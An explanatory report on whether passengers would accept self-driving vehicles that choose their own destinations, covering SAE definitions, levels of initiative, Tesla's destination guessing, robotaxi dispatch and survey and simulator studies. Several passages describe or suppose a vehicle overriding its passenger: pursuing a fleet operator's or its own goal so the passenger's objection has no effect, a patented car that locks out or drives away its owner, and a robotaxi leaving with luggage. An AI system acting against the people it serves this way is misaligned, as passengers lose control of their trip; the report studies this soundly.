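# Would passengers accept autonomous vehicles that choose their own goals?

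## What does it mean for a vehicle to choose its own goal?

A self-driving vehicle steers, brakes and responds to traffic without a human driver. Some companies run such vehicles as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. Waymo was the first to offer these rides, in 2020. On an ordinary ride, the passenger enters an address and the car works out how to reach it. A vehicle that chose its own goals would also decide where to go or what tasks to take on. It might pick a destination, change it, or make a commitment that binds the vehicle or the passenger later, such as a booking, a purchase or a promised pick-up.

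Engineers often illustrate the idea of a vehicle choosing its own goal with a car that is told "drive me to work" and goes to the beach instead. Synopsys, a company that sells chip-design software, uses almost exactly this example on an undated public page to explain why the engineers' association SAE writes "automated" where most people write "autonomous". SAE's official explanation of the word choice doesn't mention a beach, so the example probably came from elsewhere. The earliest date given for it is July 2012. WonderHowTo's *Driverless, Autonomous, Self-Driving*, an undated article about the naming of the technology, describes a conference that month at which Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at Berkeley, argued that a vehicle could never be autonomous because the word implies self-government. The article says that Google's self-driving car team was sharing a similar joke about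 the beach at the time. Basic Thinking (2019), a German technology site, instead credits an unnamed Nissan engineer who spoke to the magazine Autotrader. Both accounts are second-hand. Google's engineers have the better claim based on the dates, and the Nissan engineer may have been repeating an existing joke.

Every version of the joke uses the beach to make the word "autonomous" look silly, and nobody telling it proposes to build the car. Basic Thinking adds that companies are not really working on such a vehicle and that people might not want one. The claim about what people want is empirical, and to test it we need to describe more exactly what the car in the joke has done.

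### Three layers of driving

The usual division of driving into strategic, tactical and operational layers comes from a 1985 chapter by the Dutch psychologist John Michon. A nurse who has to be at a hospital across town by eight makes strategic decisions first, such as whether to go in at all, when to leave, whether to take the car, and whether the ring road is faster than the bridge at that hour. Once she is moving, she makes tactical decisions, such as whether to overtake a bus, how fast to drive in the rain and when to change lanes for the exit. The operational layer consists of split-second reactions, such as steering slightly to stay in lane in a gust of wind or braking when a dog runs out.

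A car that takes a passenger to the beach when she asked to go elsewhere can still do everything on the two lower layers perfectly. It can keep its distance, signal at each turn and park neatly by the dunes. The error is only in the strategic layer, where the destination is chosen.

Engineers do not count choosing a destination as part of automated driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), the field's reference document, adopts Michon's division of driving into strategic, tactical and operational layers. It defines the "dynamic driving task" as the lower two: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. The definition excludes "strategic functions such as trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints". The six levels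 of driving automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), depend on how much of the dynamic driving task the system performs, who takes over when something fails, and whether the system works only under certain conditions. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere on the road that a typically skilled human could, but a car can meet that definition even if a person has to enter every destination.

Nor does goal choice need any driving automation. Ride-hailing software already decides which passenger a human driver in an ordinary car will fetch next.

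The strategic layer covers more than goal choice, though, because it also includes route planning, and the ring road and the bridge are just two routes to the same hospital. Adding a waypoint can be a choice of means or of goal. A car that adds a charging stop because the battery would not otherwise last has chosen a means, while one that adds a pharmacy stop because the nurse's prescription is ready has given her trip a second purpose.

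### Autonomy over means and autonomy over goals

SAE International lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms for several reasons. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence had long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Other people then broadened it to cover everything the system does, until it meant the same as "automated". That usage leaves unclear whether a vehicle relies on outside communication for important functions, in which case SAE International would call it cooperative. People also disagree about which levels of driving automation the word covers. Some reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American states have defined it to start at about Level 3. Finally, autonomy means self-governance in jurisprudence, and SAE International holds that even the most advanced driving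 systems do not govern themselves, since they run on algorithms and "obey the commands of users".

The appeal to algorithms is weak. An algorithm can select a destination as well as a lane, so a car that chose to go to the beach would still be running on algorithms. The argument from obedience is better, but it describes how companies build vehicles now and doesn't show that they couldn't build them differently. It also depends on who counts as a user. SAE International's list of users includes both passengers and the dispatchers of driverless fleets, so a robotaxi could follow its dispatcher, disregard its passenger, and still be obeying a user.

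The advice came too late to change the language. According to WonderHowTo, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar then at Stanford, told the same 2012 conference that the law had already settled on "autonomous". Nevada and California were preparing rules for testing "autonomous vehicles". The word still has several meanings. Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang (2017) studied how users experience and express changing notions of autonomy by filming 14 people inside a simulated autonomous vehicle at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley and interviewing them afterwards. The sample is too small to represent the public, but the ambiguity matters when reading surveys, because a person who agrees to ride in an "autonomous vehicle" has probably agreed to let it steer, and may never have thought about letting it decide where to go.

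In the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi drew a clearer distinction in his theory of software agents. An agent has autonomy over means when somebody else sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it. It has autonomy over goals when it has goals of its own and decides which to pursue. An agent with autonomy over goals can still do what others ask, but it adopts another's goal only if doing so serves a goal it already has, so it weighs each request and can refuse.

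Every self-driving car has considerable autonomy over means, and car designers often use "autonomy" in that sense. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (Zepf, Stampf and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Mercedes-Benz and two universities, defines autonomy as the ability to achieve a given goal without human intervention. It treats proactive behaviour, in which the system starts a task on the user's behalf without waiting for a command, as an added layer of initiative. Such initiative still falls short of Castelfranchi's autonomy over goals, because a system can start a task unasked and serve only the user's purposes.

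### Whose goal is it?

Suppose a nurse asks a car to take her to the hospital and it takes her to the sea. We cannot tell from the destination alone whether the car chose its own goal, because several sequences of events could have led there.

A car may predict that its passenger would rather be at the beach because her calendar shows that the hospital has cancelled her shift, the sun is out, and she spent her last three free days at the same beach. The beach is then an inferred goal, which the vehicle adopts because it predicts that the passenger wants it. Red Hat's *What is an autonomous vehicle?*, a page from a software company, gives a more serious example, in which the passenger falls ill on the way and the car takes them to get care without being asked. This also seems to be an inferred goal, although Red Hat presents it as a choice that is truly the vehicle's own. The car goes to the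 clinic because it infers that the passenger wants treatment, and it would have no reason to go there if the passenger were well. If it has misread the signs, the passenger can complain that it misjudged them, but hardly that it was pursuing its own interests.

In another history, the fleet operator expects a rush of customers on the seafront at noon and sends the car there with the nurse still inside. This is a third-party goal, one set by someone other than the passenger. A lender or the police could also set one. SAE International's definitions allow such goals. It notes that in ride-hailing and delivery fleets, the timing, the route and even the choice of destination may be automated, in line with purposes that the dispatcher defines. An operator would normally use this to position empty cars, but the definitions don't require the car to be empty.

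A vehicle's own goal is one that it generates from its standing motives, not to serve a request or a prediction of one. Suppose a car's makers give it a lasting motive to travel roads it has not yet seen, and one morning it chooses the coast road over the hospital. The goal is the car's own even though the makers installed the motive, because they did not choose the destination and may not have foreseen or wanted it. Human appetites also have origins outside the person who has them, yet we still consider a hungry person's goal of eating their own. The distinction is less clear if the company installed the motive to collect data for its maps. It then helps to ask whether the car would give up its detours once the company had all the data it needed.

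Lastly, the speech software may have made a mistake. The nurse asked for the hospital on Beech Street, and the software turned this into "beach". The car then heads for the beach as competently as it would in the other cases, going round roadworks and correcting for missed turns, even though it hasn't chosen this goal. Purposeful movement is therefore no proof of choice. SAE International's definition of a system failure doesn't cover this mistake, because it is limited to malfunctions that prevent the system from reliably performing its part of the dynamic driving task, and this car is driving correctly to the wrong place. A true failure can also look like a choice. When a Level 4 vehicle, which drives itself within set limits and needs no human to take over, develops a serious fault, it has to bring itself to a stable stop. SAE International allows that this may involve returning to the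 dispatcher's facility, and a passenger who saw the car pass her hospital on the way there might well think it had chosen a new destination.

The practical difference lies in what it would take to make the car turn round.

| Why the car is at the beach | What would turn it round |
|---|---|
| Inferred goal: it predicted that she wanted to go there | Evidence that she does not |
| Third-party goal: the fleet operator sent it | A new instruction from the operator |
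| Own goal: its drive to see new roads favoured the coast | A stronger motive, or the satisfaction of this one |
| Malfunction: it misheard the address | The correct address |

A passenger should be able to correct a misheard address by saying "no, the hospital." The same words should correct a mistaken prediction about what she wants, if the designers gave her instructions priority over the car's predictions. But if the car is following a fleet operator's order or a goal of its own, her objection has no effect unless someone built the car to yield to it. In these last two cases, the passenger has lost control of the trip and has not merely been misunderstood.

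Researchers have mainly studied inferred goals, where a vehicle or assistant anticipates what its users want. Almost none have put people in a vehicle with goals of its own, so the existing results only partly apply to that case. A passenger who likes it when a car guesses that she wants to stop for coffee may not accept a car that stops for its own reasons.

### Five levels of initiative

Apart from the question of whose goal it is, there is the question of how far the vehicle goes without being told. Earlier authors have offered scales of three, four, five and ten steps for this, and Zepf and colleagues found no agreement among them. They therefore held a two-hour online workshop with six specialists, three from universities and three from industry, who collected existing schemes, grouped them and voted on which levels mattered. Three of the researchers then settled the final list. It has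 five levels, and the pharmacy stop shows how they differ:

- **Level 0:** the person acts unaided. The nurse remembers her prescription and adds the stop herself.
- **Level 1:** the system suggests. The car mentions that the prescription is ready, and she adds the stop if she likes.
- **Level 2:** the system acts after approval. The car offers to make the stop and does so once she agrees.
- **Level 3:** the system acts unless vetoed. The car announces the stop and makes it if she does not object.
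- **Level 4:** the system acts alone. The car pulls up at the pharmacy.

The largest step is probably from Level 2 to Level 3, where the car begins to treat a passenger's silence as consent. If the nurse has fallen asleep, a Level 2 car drives on to the hospital, while a Level 3 car stops at the pharmacy. When the car makes commitments, this difference can cost money, because a veto does little good after the car has paid for something nonrefundable.

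These levels are easily confused with SAE International's, which also start at zero but describe who does the driving. A car at SAE Level 5 may have no initiative about where it goes. Initiative is also independent of the kind of goal. A fleet operator that earns a commission from a café can have the car recommend it (Level 1) or stop there without asking (Level 4), and a car whose own goal is to see new roads might only propose the scenic route. The scale is a working convention that a small group devised for in-car functions in general and later used in a survey of licence holders. Applying it to the choice of destinations and commitments is an extension, though a natural one.

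### Predictability, trust, acceptance and perceived control

Predictability is how well a passenger can say in advance what the vehicle will do. A vehicle can be predictable even if it ignores instructions, such as a car that drives to the beach every sunny Friday whatever anyone says. Predictability also differs from legibility, which is how quickly a person can work out the vehicle's goal by watching it move.

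Trust means a person's willingness to rely on the vehicle when the outcome is uncertain and matters to them. People can trust a machine with one job but not another, so the nurse may trust the car's brakes completely and still doubt its judgement about her morning plans. Studies of trust in automated driving therefore usually measure trust in the two lower layers.

Researchers use "acceptance" to mean willingness to use the vehicle, and they measure it by asking people what they intend to do or by recording what they do. The two measures can give different results. Someone who says in a survey that she would never get into a robotaxi may take one, even without trusting it much, if the last bus has gone and the alternative is a long walk in the rain.

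Perceived control is the passenger's belief that they can change what the vehicle does. Passengers may trust a button that does nothing or fail to notice an override that works. SAE International strongly discourages using the word "control" without qualification because it has so many technical, legal and popular meanings. The distinction matters here because a passenger can control one layer of a trip without controlling another. SAE International suggests that passengers in cars with no provision for a human driver may be able to demand a stop, for instance by pulling an emergency lever. With such a lever, the nurse could end her trip to the beach but could not make the car take her to the hospital.

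## Do any vehicles choose their own goals today?

No manufacturer is known to sell a passenger vehicle that chooses its own goals. Tesla sells cars that will pick a destination before anyone has entered one, but they do so by predicting what the driver wants. Robotaxis go wherever the fleet operator sends them between rides. The closest working examples are a research program that commanded ships in a naval simulator and the software that picks rocks to study on Mars.

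### Guessing where the driver wants to go

In 2017, Tesla told buyers that if a passenger said nothing, its future self-driving feature would take them to the next appointment in their calendar, or home if the calendar was empty. Inverse reported this along with a remark by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the car "won't even need to ask you most of the time". This would be Level 4 on the scale of initiative, because the car would set off for a place that nobody had named or approved.

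Three years later, a driver testing an early version found that it would drive without a destination. CleanTechnica's *Tesla “Full Self-Driving” Beta* (2020) reports that its writer, like most people, had assumed the system would refuse to start. Musk told the site that the car should default to the calendar, home or work “depending on context”, so presumably it did not do so yet. A car driving without a destination hasn't chosen a goal in any useful sense, even if it handles every junction well.

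Automatic Navigation, the feature that owners can use today, does less than was promised. Owners have to switch it on and connect their phone's calendar. According to Tesla's *Maps and Navigation*, a page of the Model Y owner's manual, the software then looks for an event within two hours of the driver getting in and suggests its address. It can also set a route to the owner's workplace if the car is at home between 5 and 11 a.m. on a weekday, and a route home if the car is at work between 3 and 11 p.m. Any address the driver enters by hand replaces the automatic one.

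The calendar suggestion is Level 1 on the scale. The commuting route is closer to Level 3, since it stays set unless the driver changes it. But the fixed hours are crude. They don't help a nurse who leaves home at seven in the evening for a night shift. If she takes a Tuesday off and leaves for the sea at nine in the morning, the car may well suggest the hospital.

In August 2026 Tesla extended the feature to other places the driver visits regularly. Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), a third-party copy of the release notes, gives the example of a school drop-off on the way to work, and Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update* (2026) adds the gym on the way home. These stops are goals in themselves, like the stop at the pharmacy. Most of the other choices the navigation system makes without being asked are about how to reach a goal, such as taking the fastest of several routes if the driver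 doesn't pick one in time.

A wrong guess does little harm if the car only shows the route, but some of these cars can also drive it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and turns on most roads while a driver watches and stays ready to take over. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, if the driver hasn't chosen a destination, the car takes the most probable path or suggests a destination based on the person's driving. The driver still has to press a button to start the system, and can end it by braking or turning the wheel. Because that press approves both the driving and the destination on the screen, a driver who doesn't look first may agree to a destination she hasn't noticed.

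*Had interesting bug/feature, I assume this would repro on other cars too?*, a post on the Tesla Motors Club forum, describes one way a car's guess about its destination can go wrong. The owner left home, let the car assume that the destination was work, added a stop along the way and turned on Full Self-Driving. When the car reached the stop, it started navigating back home. The owner's theory is that the software treated work as only a guess, then guessed again at the stop and chose home because the car was no longer there. This is a single report and the explanation is unconfirmed. If it is right, the software did not treat adding a stop as agreement to the rest of the trip, as a human chauffeur would.

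In November 2026, Tesla began giving early testers a version of Full Self-Driving that also guesses where the owner wants to park, choosing a space based on their parking history, Teslarati reported in *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The map shows other spaces, so the driver can pick a different one.

### What in-car assistants do without a command

Many carmakers now offer voice assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In Tesla's cars, the assistant takes less initiative than the navigation system. When Tesla installed Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI, in July 2025, it could not operate any part of the car. By the summer of 2026, Electrek reported, it could make phone calls, play music, adjust the climate control and open the glovebox. Teslascope's *Update Rollout*, another copy of Tesla's release notes, adds that it can enter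 and edit destinations. Grok does all this on request. The closest it comes to speaking first is a reminder tied to a place, such as one to pick up milk near home, which the driver has to request beforehand.

Other manufacturers reached this point before Tesla. TechRadar's *La actualización de verano de Tesla convierte a Grok en el asistente* (2026) notes that Chinese carmakers have long sold assistants that can open the windows or control other important functions, and that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have combined language models with their voice assistants. This compares how many requests the assistants can carry out, but an assistant could carry out many different requests without ever starting anything itself.

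In *ProVoice*, a driving-simulator study, Susak, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that many commercial assistants remain reactive, so the driver has to wake them with a phrase such as "Hey, Mercedes" or Škoda's "Okay Laura". They cite BMW's assistant and Google's predictive route adjustment as attempts at more proactive behaviour, although Google's feature changes the route but not the destination. Zepf and colleagues write that commercial products in cars and smart homes still mainly make proactive suggestions. The two accounts are compatible if most assistants wait for a command and the few that speak first usually stop at Level 1. Both are brief remarks in papers about other subjects, not market surveys, so a recent model could have gone further.

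The restraint seems to reflect designers' choices more than technical limits. Zepf and colleagues note that language models can already call software functions in response to context, which would let them act on a user's behalf. An assistant that can change the destination at the driver's request already has most of what it needs to do so without being asked. Tesla has so far limited Grok to acting on request, and its release notes for the summer of 2026 list no function that would let Grok book or buy anything unprompted.

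### Vehicles that serve the fleet

Between rides, a robotaxi gets its goals from the operator's software. When someone requests a ride, the software picks a car, usually one that can get there soon without leaving another customer waiting. When there are no requests, the software decides whether the car should stay put, move towards an area with predicted demand, charge, or return to a depot.

Operators keep most of the details of their software private, but researchers have published methods that show the logic. *On-demand High-capacity Ride-sharing via Dynamic Trip-Vehicle Assignment* (Alonso-Mora, Samaranayake and colleagues, 2017) describes one for shared vehicles. The program first works out which requests could share a ride and which vehicles could serve them within set limits on waiting and delay. It then chooses the combination of assignments with the lowest total penalty, where leaving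 a request unserved adds a large penalty. Finally, it sends idle vehicles towards the places where requests went unserved and starts again with the next batch. In a simulation based on records of New York taxi rides, 3,000 four-seat vehicles could serve 98 per cent of the demand, with an average wait of 2.8 minutes and an average delay of 3.5 minutes.

A shared car may delay a passenger by turning off to collect a stranger, without giving her a chance to object. She agreed to such detours in general when she booked a shared ride, normally for a lower fare, but not to this particular one. Pooled ride-hailing services with human drivers have worked like this for years, so it is probably the most familiar case of a vehicle taking on a third party's goal with a passenger inside.

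Operators also move drop-off points. If a van is blocking the kerb outside the hospital, a robotaxi may stop round the corner, and the nurse has to walk. This is a choice of means, since the car is still taking her to work. If the operator had moved the stop because cars can leave more quickly from there, the car would be serving a third-party goal. The nurse has the same walk either way, and she usually can't tell which reason applied.

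The passenger's authority over a robotaxi ends with the ride, as a businessman named Di Jin found in 2026. He took a Waymo to San Jose airport, got out and pressed the button to open the boot, but it stayed shut and the car drove away with his suitcase. Customer support told him that the car was already returning to a depot and could not come back, so he boarded his flight without clothes or work notes. Jacobs suggests in *That time when a Waymo robotaxi drove off with a passenger's luggage* that the software had closed the ride before the boot opened, which released the car for its next task. Waymo found the suitcase later that day. It first refused to pay for shipping but later said it had waived the fee.

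A missed or delayed command kept the boot shut, and the car then left to follow an ordinary third-party goal. Human taxi drivers also leave for the next job, but most would stop if a customer banged on the boot. Jin could have changed the car's destination a few minutes earlier. Once the ride had ended, only Waymo could turn the car round, and the company told him this was impossible. The car was not trying to take his luggage, and whoever planned its next trip probably did not know the luggage was there.

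In *Systems and Methods to Repossess a Vehicle*, a patent application that the US patent office published in February 2023, Ford described a car that could act against an owner who fell behind on loan payments and ignored the lender's messages. The lender's computer could switch off features such as the air conditioning, then make the car emit an unpleasant sound, and then lock the owner out. A self-driving car could move to a spot where a tow truck could reach it more easily, or drive to the repossession agency. If the car was worth too little to justify recovering it, it could drive itself to a scrapyard. Ford said it had no plans to use the idea, and it later abandoned the application.

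Advertisers are another possible source of goals. In 2014, Google obtained a US patent, *Transportation-Aware Physical Advertising Conversions*, for a system that offers a shopper a free or discounted ride to an advertiser's premises. The software compares the cost of the ride with the profit the advertiser can expect from the visit, and the patent allows for the ride to be in a driverless car. The shopper decides whether to accept, so this is at most Level 2. To offer sponsored detours at Level 3 or 4, a company would need to change little more than the step where the shopper agrees. Companies patent many things they never build, so neither document is evidence of a product.

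### Software that forms new goals

Researchers have built software that can drop the goal it is pursuing and take up another. They call the general approach goal reasoning. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, presented an influential version, a program called ARTUE that controlled simulated ships. The same loop could in principle run in a car that is taking the nurse to the hospital:

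1. **Expect.** The planner produces a plan and, along with it, a prediction of what the car should observe at each stage. At 7:40 it should be crossing the bridge in moving traffic.
2. **Detect a discrepancy.** The car compares the prediction with its sensors. The traffic has stopped and there is water on the road.
3. **Explain it.** The program searches for a fact it can't observe directly that would account for the difference. The river may have burst its banks.
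4. **Form a new goal.** Rules connect situations to goals. One rule might tell the car to warn other road users of a danger, which in this case means parking across the approach to the bridge with its lights flashing.
5. **Rank the goals.** Each goal has a level of importance, and the car pursues the most important one. It either stays to block the road or carries on to the hospital another way.

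If the car found a bridge flooded and only looked for another, it would be changing how it reaches its goal. Staying to guard the flooded bridge would be a goal of its own, because the car would be acting on a standing motive to warn others.

Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in a simulator that the US Navy used for training. They also removed components and found that each one contributed to the program's performance. This is evidence that the loop helps a machine cope with surprises in a simulated world whose rules its designers had written down. A city street has far more surprises, each with far more possible explanations. A car that mistook a burst water main for a flood might abandon the nurse's trip unnecessarily.

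NASA uses software that picks its own targets on vehicles that carry nobody. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) has chosen targets for an instrument on the Mars rover Curiosity since 2016. The instrument fires a laser at a rock and reads the light from the vaporised material to identify what it contains. AEGIS finds outlines that look like rocks in an image from the rover's navigation cameras, measures properties such as their size and brightness, and ranks them. The rover then fires at the best candidate without waiting for instructions from Earth. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reported that over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, the software picked the most desired kind of material more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24 per cent without it.

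Scientists on Earth decide what "most desired" means. They might ask for pale outcrop one week and dark stones the next, and AEGIS has no preference between them. It also doesn't decide where the rover drives. AEGIS has unusually wide discretion, but in Castelfranchi's terms its autonomy is over means, because each rock it selects is a way of getting the measurements the scientists want. ARTUE is closer to having goals of its own, but it has never controlled a real vehicle with people inside.

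NASA also had a practical reason for using AEGIS: a radio signal can take 20 minutes to reach Mars, and a rover that has to wait for an answer may lose a day's work. This seldom applies to a car, because the passenger is usually on board and can answer a question in a few seconds. The comparison works better when the passenger is asleep or ill, or when the car is empty.

Passenger vehicles have therefore made some progress on inferring goals, more on following goals set by third parties, and none on setting their own. Tesla's cars can guess the destination, but a driver must start the car and can take over. Robotaxis have no driver, but the passenger must provide an address before the ride begins. A robotaxi that guessed the address and set off would come close to what Tesla promised in 2017. Tesla's supervised cars and robotaxis already share a driving model, according to the company's August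 release notes, as copied by Tessie. The remaining step is for a company to let a car act on its guess without approval from anyone inside.

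## How much initiative do people accept from a vehicle?

Most people want a car to suggest an action or ask first, and few want it to act alone when the action affects the journey. In surveys, drivers usually choose low levels of initiative for navigating, picking a parking space or setting off. In simulators, they agree to most of what a car proposes, which is consistent with the surveys because a proposal leaves the decision to the person. The evidence is limited to what people say they want in questionnaires and how they respond in simulators. Most of it concerns drivers, and only two of the studies put people in the position of passengers.

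### What drivers choose in a survey

Zepf and colleagues used their five levels of initiative in an online survey of 126 people with driving licences. Almost all lived in Germany, and their average age was 31. The survey listed 14 things a car might do and asked respondents which level they preferred for each. They could tick several levels, but in nearly nine cases out of ten they ticked only one.

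| Function | Average preferred level (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Provide weather update | 2.77 |
| Adapt ambient light | 2.48 |
| Provide traffic news | 1.77 |
| Change driving mode | 1.73 |
| Navigation control | 1.72 |
| Select parking space | 1.71 |
| Adjust temperature | 1.66 |
| Adjust seat position | 1.58 |
| Overtake vehicle ahead | 1.48 |
| Start a phone call | 1.25 |
| Send a text message | 1.15 |
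| Change song | 1.11 |
| Start driving | 1.07 |
| Start a movie | 0.53 |

The averages for navigation and parking fall between Level 1, where the car only makes suggestions, and Level 2, where it acts after approval. The average for weather updates is close to Level 3, where the car goes ahead unless someone objects. The average for "Start driving" is near the bottom, which suggests people would be reluctant to accept the feature Tesla described in 2017, in which the car would start driving to a destination nobody had specified.

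An average of 1.72 could mean that everyone wants Level 1 or 2, or that some people want Level 0 and others Level 4. Zepf and colleagues found wide disagreement on every function, with no level clearly ahead. The vote totals are more informative. Across all 14 functions, respondents cast 575 votes for Level 0, 465 for Level 1, 534 for Level 2, 258 for Level 3 and 245 for Level 4. Support falls by about half between Levels 2 and 3 and then hardly changes. However, the totals depend on which functions the researchers listed. Including more harmless functions, like the ambient light, would have produced more votes for the upper levels.

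To find out what makes people hold back, Zepf and colleagues also had respondents rate every function on twelve characteristics. Ratings for safety risk, social risk (the chance of embarrassment or disapproval) and privacy fell steadily as the preferred level rose. Ratings for how much safer the function could make the occupants and how magical it would feel rose with the preferred level.

The researchers then trained several machine-learning models to predict the preferred levels from these ratings. To see which characteristics mattered in one of the models, they shuffled the values of one characteristic at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling safety risk worsened the predictions most, followed by social risk and the potential to improve safety.

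Social risk may explain why respondents gave a car less freedom to send a text message than to overtake, although a text message can't cause a crash by itself. It could also matter when a car chooses a destination. Suppose the nurse is giving a colleague a lift to the hospital and the car stops at the pharmacy to collect her prescription. The stop is safe and saves her time, but her colleague learns something she may have wanted to keep private.

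The models were poor at predicting what individual people wanted. On a measure that penalises both missed levels and wrongly predicted ones, the best model scored 42 per cent, while a trivial rule that always predicted all five levels scored 37 per cent. A model given only the name of the function, and none of the ratings, did about as well as the best one. The models barely beat the trivial rule when tested on a function left out of training. They were better at ranking the functions. The correlation between the predicted and actual average levels was between 0.61 and 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. A designer could therefore use the characteristics to guess which functions people would hand over more readily, but not what a particular passenger wants.

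Average differences between functions, such as parking and temperature control, account for 20 per cent of the variance in how much initiative respondents prefer. Differences in how much initiative each person prefers overall account for another 20 per cent. The remaining 60 per cent is a mix of individual preferences about particular functions and noise. One driver might let the car choose a parking space but not change the temperature, while another might want the reverse. Because respondents answered only once, it is unclear how much of this 60 per cent reflects lasting preferences and how much reflects careless answers. If much of it is lasting, a single initiative setting for the whole car would suit few people.

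The survey also leaves "navigation control" undefined. One respondent may have imagined a detour round a traffic jam and another a new destination, and each might have answered quite differently with the other's interpretation in mind. The researchers deliberately gave no scenarios, so respondents also had to decide whether they were driving, late for work or asleep in the back. The average of 1.72 is the survey's closest measure of attitudes to goal choice, but it may mostly reflect attitudes to route choice.

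### Trusting a car and letting it act

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, found that people who trust a car do not necessarily give it more freedom in every situation. They asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine sitting in the driver's seat of a self-driving car in two situations, illustrated with computer-generated pictures. In one, another car cuts in dangerously on a busy motorway. In the other, the car suddenly slows to 20 kilometres an hour on an empty suburban street, before a school comes into view from behind some trees.

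Each story had three scenes. After each scene, participants chose what they would do from a list that ranged from letting the car continue to taking over. The researchers converted these answers into SAE levels from 0 to 3. To measure trust, they asked participants which of several statements they agreed with, such as that the car was reliable or that they did not feel safe in it.

People who trusted the car more on the motorway also tended to trust it more in the suburb (correlation 0.58). But the level of automation they accepted on the motorway did not predict the level they accepted in the suburb (correlation −0.002).

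A likely explanation for a correlation so close to zero is that drivers' trust stays fairly stable across situations, but they decide each time whether to let the car act. Bad measurement could also contribute, since random answers would produce a correlation near zero, but it is probably not the whole explanation. The accepted level correlated with trust at 0.576, so the answers must have captured something real. One participant took over in the suburb and then said that 20 kilometres an hour was too slow, which shows that people can disagree with a cautious car as well as a reckless one.

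Tanevska and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and their levels describe who drives rather than how much initiative people want a vehicle to take in choosing goals. If the pattern carries over to choosing goals, the nurse's trust in the car would be a poor predictor of which decisions she would let it make. She might let it choose a café on her day off but not a clinic when she is ill.

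Two earlier surveys of the same kind of automation found that acceptance falls at the higher levels. *Towards Autonomous Cars* (Rödel, Stadler and colleagues, 2014) found that people most readily accepted the levels already available in modern cars, and expected less control and less fun as automation increased. *Assessing Public Perception of Self-Driving Cars* (Hewitt, Politis and colleagues, 2019) found that people were less willing to use highly automated cars. Both surveys came before Waymo opened its driverless rides, so respondents were mostly judging something they had never tried, and may have preferred the existing levels because they were familiar. The later result from Tanevska and colleagues suggests that one person's preferred level may also depend on the street.

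### What drivers say yes to

Drivers may behave differently when a car actually speaks to them than they say they would in a survey. *How Users React to Proactive Voice Assistant Behavior While Driving* (Schmidt, Minker and Werner, 2020) tested this with 42 drivers aged 22 to 65 in a simulator. The drivers followed another car along a motorway at 110 kilometres an hour while a voice assistant talked to them. A hidden operator chose the assistant's lines from a prepared set so that speech recognition errors would not affect the results.

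Every driver tried two assistants. One waited for the driver to make a request, which the experimenters prompted. The other spoke without being asked. Both covered the same six topics: re-routing, refuelling, being late for an appointment, parking, taking a break and the news.

The second assistant phrased its suggestions as questions. When the car had fuel for another 150 kilometres, the assistant asked whether to look for a petrol station. If the driver agreed, it found one and asked again before adding it as a stop. This is Level 2 on the scale of initiative, with two requests for approval.

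Drivers agreed to an average of 73.8 per cent of suggestions on the five most accepted topics. This average leaves out the sixth topic, news, which also received the lowest rating (2.81 out of 5). Acceptance averaged 82.5 per cent for the top four topics, but 61 per cent of drivers turned down the fifth, a suggestion to take a break because the car had detected tiredness.

Drivers did not necessarily dislike the break suggestion, which they rated 3.57 out of 5 on average. People can therefore approve of a car that watches for tiredness and still keep driving when it suggests a break. The experimenters had scripted the suggestion, and many of the drivers who heard it were probably wide awake. If the assistant had pulled into a service area instead of only suggesting a break, it would have annoyed most of them.

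Asking first can also reveal when and how drivers want help. When the assistant offered to find a petrol station, 64 per cent of drivers accepted and 19 per cent refused, but another 14 per cent asked for a reminder when the tank was emptier. For an appointment, the assistant offered to call someone named Anna or text her that the driver would be 15 minutes late. In response, 41 per cent asked for a text, 20 per cent asked for a call, and 37 per cent said only "yes", which left the choice open. Without asking, the car would have had to choose when to stop and whether to call or text, and it would have chosen wrongly for some of the drivers who wanted its help.

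Drivers also answered the second assistant faster than the first, by about a second or more on the four topics the researchers compared. Schmidt and colleagues interpret this as a sign of lower mental load, but their mental load questionnaire showed only minor differences between the two assistants.

Most drivers said unprompted suggestions were rather or extremely important to them. But 33 of the 42 wanted to be able to switch them off by topic, and five wanted to be able to switch them off altogether. Four saw no need for a switch.

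Susak and colleagues cite a higher figure for this experiment. They write that drivers in an on-road study by Schmidt and colleagues accepted re-routing to parking in 95 per cent of cases, and they give this as a reason for using parking in their own experiment. However, the Schmidt study took place in a simulator and treated re-routing and parking as separate topics, and its written results don't include a 95 per cent acceptance rate for either. The published averages are compatible with such a rate on one topic, most plausibly re-routing, which drivers rated highest. They don't support using it as the acceptance rate for a car that redirects people to a car park.

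### Unrequested parking in virtual reality

Susak and colleagues ran their own experiment in ProVoice, a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals. Nineteen drivers, seven of them with provisional licences, travelled through a virtual town to a meeting at a coffee shop with no parking outside. Shortly before they arrived, the assistant responded to the problem at one of the five levels of initiative. At Level 1, it mentioned that there seemed to be no parking, and the driver could ask for a search. At Level 2, it asked whether it should look for a space. At Level 3, it announced that it would redirect the driver to a car park 0.2 miles away, at £2 an hour, unless the driver interrupted. At Level 4, it had already changed the route.

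In this report's terms, picking the car park is a choice of means, since the driver is still going to the meeting. The assistant controlled only the directions, and the driver steered even at Level 4. A driverless car that made the same decision would take the passenger to the car park whether or not she had listened to the announcement.

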